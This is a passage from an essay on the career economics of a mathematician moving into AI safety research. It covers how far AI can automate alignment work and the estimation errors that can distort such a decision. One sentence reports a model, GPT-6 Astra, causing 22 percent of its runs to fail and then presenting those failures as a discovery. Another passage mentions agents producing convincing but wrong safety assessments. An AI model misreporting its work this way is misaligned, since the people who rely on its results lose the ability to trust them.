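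Both experiments used problems with a numerical score, which much of safety research lacks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without intending to deceive. Many alignment tasks have no clear criteria for success, and people make systematic errors when judging them, so mistakes could go unnoticed and add up. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks researchers can safely automate the work that experiments or formal proofs can check, then use a great deal of that work to help automate the rest. On either view, the field for now most needs people who can tell whether a result is right without a score.

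#### Which human work gains value

Suppose a project takes 80 hours of carrying out a plan and 20 hours of deciding what to do and whether the result is sound. If AI takes over the 80 hours, a person who is good at the other 20 can complete five times as many projects. Her value probably rises, though by less than five times if the extra projects are less promising. Someone who can only carry out plans now competes with an agent that costs $22 an hour. A donor could buy about 13,600 agent-hours with the $300,000 a year that one post might cost, though these would be of little use without someone to set the problems and check the answers.

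Africa makes much the same distinction. Writing in March, he expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months. He thought the main shortage was of people who could turn a vague worry, such as whether a model might be deceptive, into a question precise enough to test. He expected AI to improve this work by a factor of about two, with no large jump for 18 months. He concluded that the returns to funding the right mathematicians would rise a lot, which is encouraging for this recruit if she is best at formulating questions.

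He tentatively expected AI to take over well-scoped mathematics 6 to 12 months after experimental machine learning. At the time, the best models solved about half of the problems in FrontierMath's easier tiers, which suggested to him that such mathematics was roughly as hard for AI as open-ended engineering. By his dates, AI would take over well-scoped mathematics between March 2027 and March 2028, but scores on FrontierMath's hardest problems have risen fast, which suggests that it could happen sooner. A mathematician who moves into safety research to prove precisely stated theorems may therefore not have that job for long.

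Human judgement may not stay scarce for long either. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's success rate was 51 percent in November 2025 and 64 percent the following April. The researchers may have been doing unusually badly at those points, which would inflate Claude's success rate.

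Tests of whole jobs give a less impressive picture. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. The best model met 65 percent of the requirements for human staff and did worst on open-ended tasks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of its runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none of the six met the staff standard. OpenAI's records show similar limits. Its research staff used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work in August, but high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. People had to step in at least once on over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four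 to eight hours.

The same records give the mathematician a reason to ask any employer how much AI use it will pay for. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, or about $150,000 over a working year. If the nonprofit can't afford anything similar, she will produce less there than her skills would allow, and *S* should be lower.

### Errors to check for

Four mistakes can each reverse the answer, and the mathematician's figures show by how much.

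- Using an average for the margin. If every doubling of the field has done equal good since the first researcher, the average member of a field of 3,000 has added eight times as much as the next recruit will. An average of $10 million a year looks like more than twice the break-even value, but the recruit adds only $1.25 million.
- Counting a placement as an addition. Setting *a* at 1 because she got the job lowers the threshold from $4.25 million to $2.75 million. For a fellowship graduate whose true *a* is 0.2, the right figure is $11.75 million.
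- Ignoring the vacated post. If she forgets that mathematics loses anything, *b* is zero and the threshold drops to $500,000. If she forgets that universities can replace people, she makes the opposite mistake. With replacements seven times in ten, the threshold is $1.75 million, well below the $4.67 million she would get by assuming none.
- Valuing one side by pay and the other by social benefit. Pricing both mathematics and ordinary work at her $100,000 university salary, while counting every life that safety research might save, cuts the threshold to $100,000. Pricing safety research at the nonprofit's $160,000 salary and mathematics at its full $3 million makes the move look absurd.
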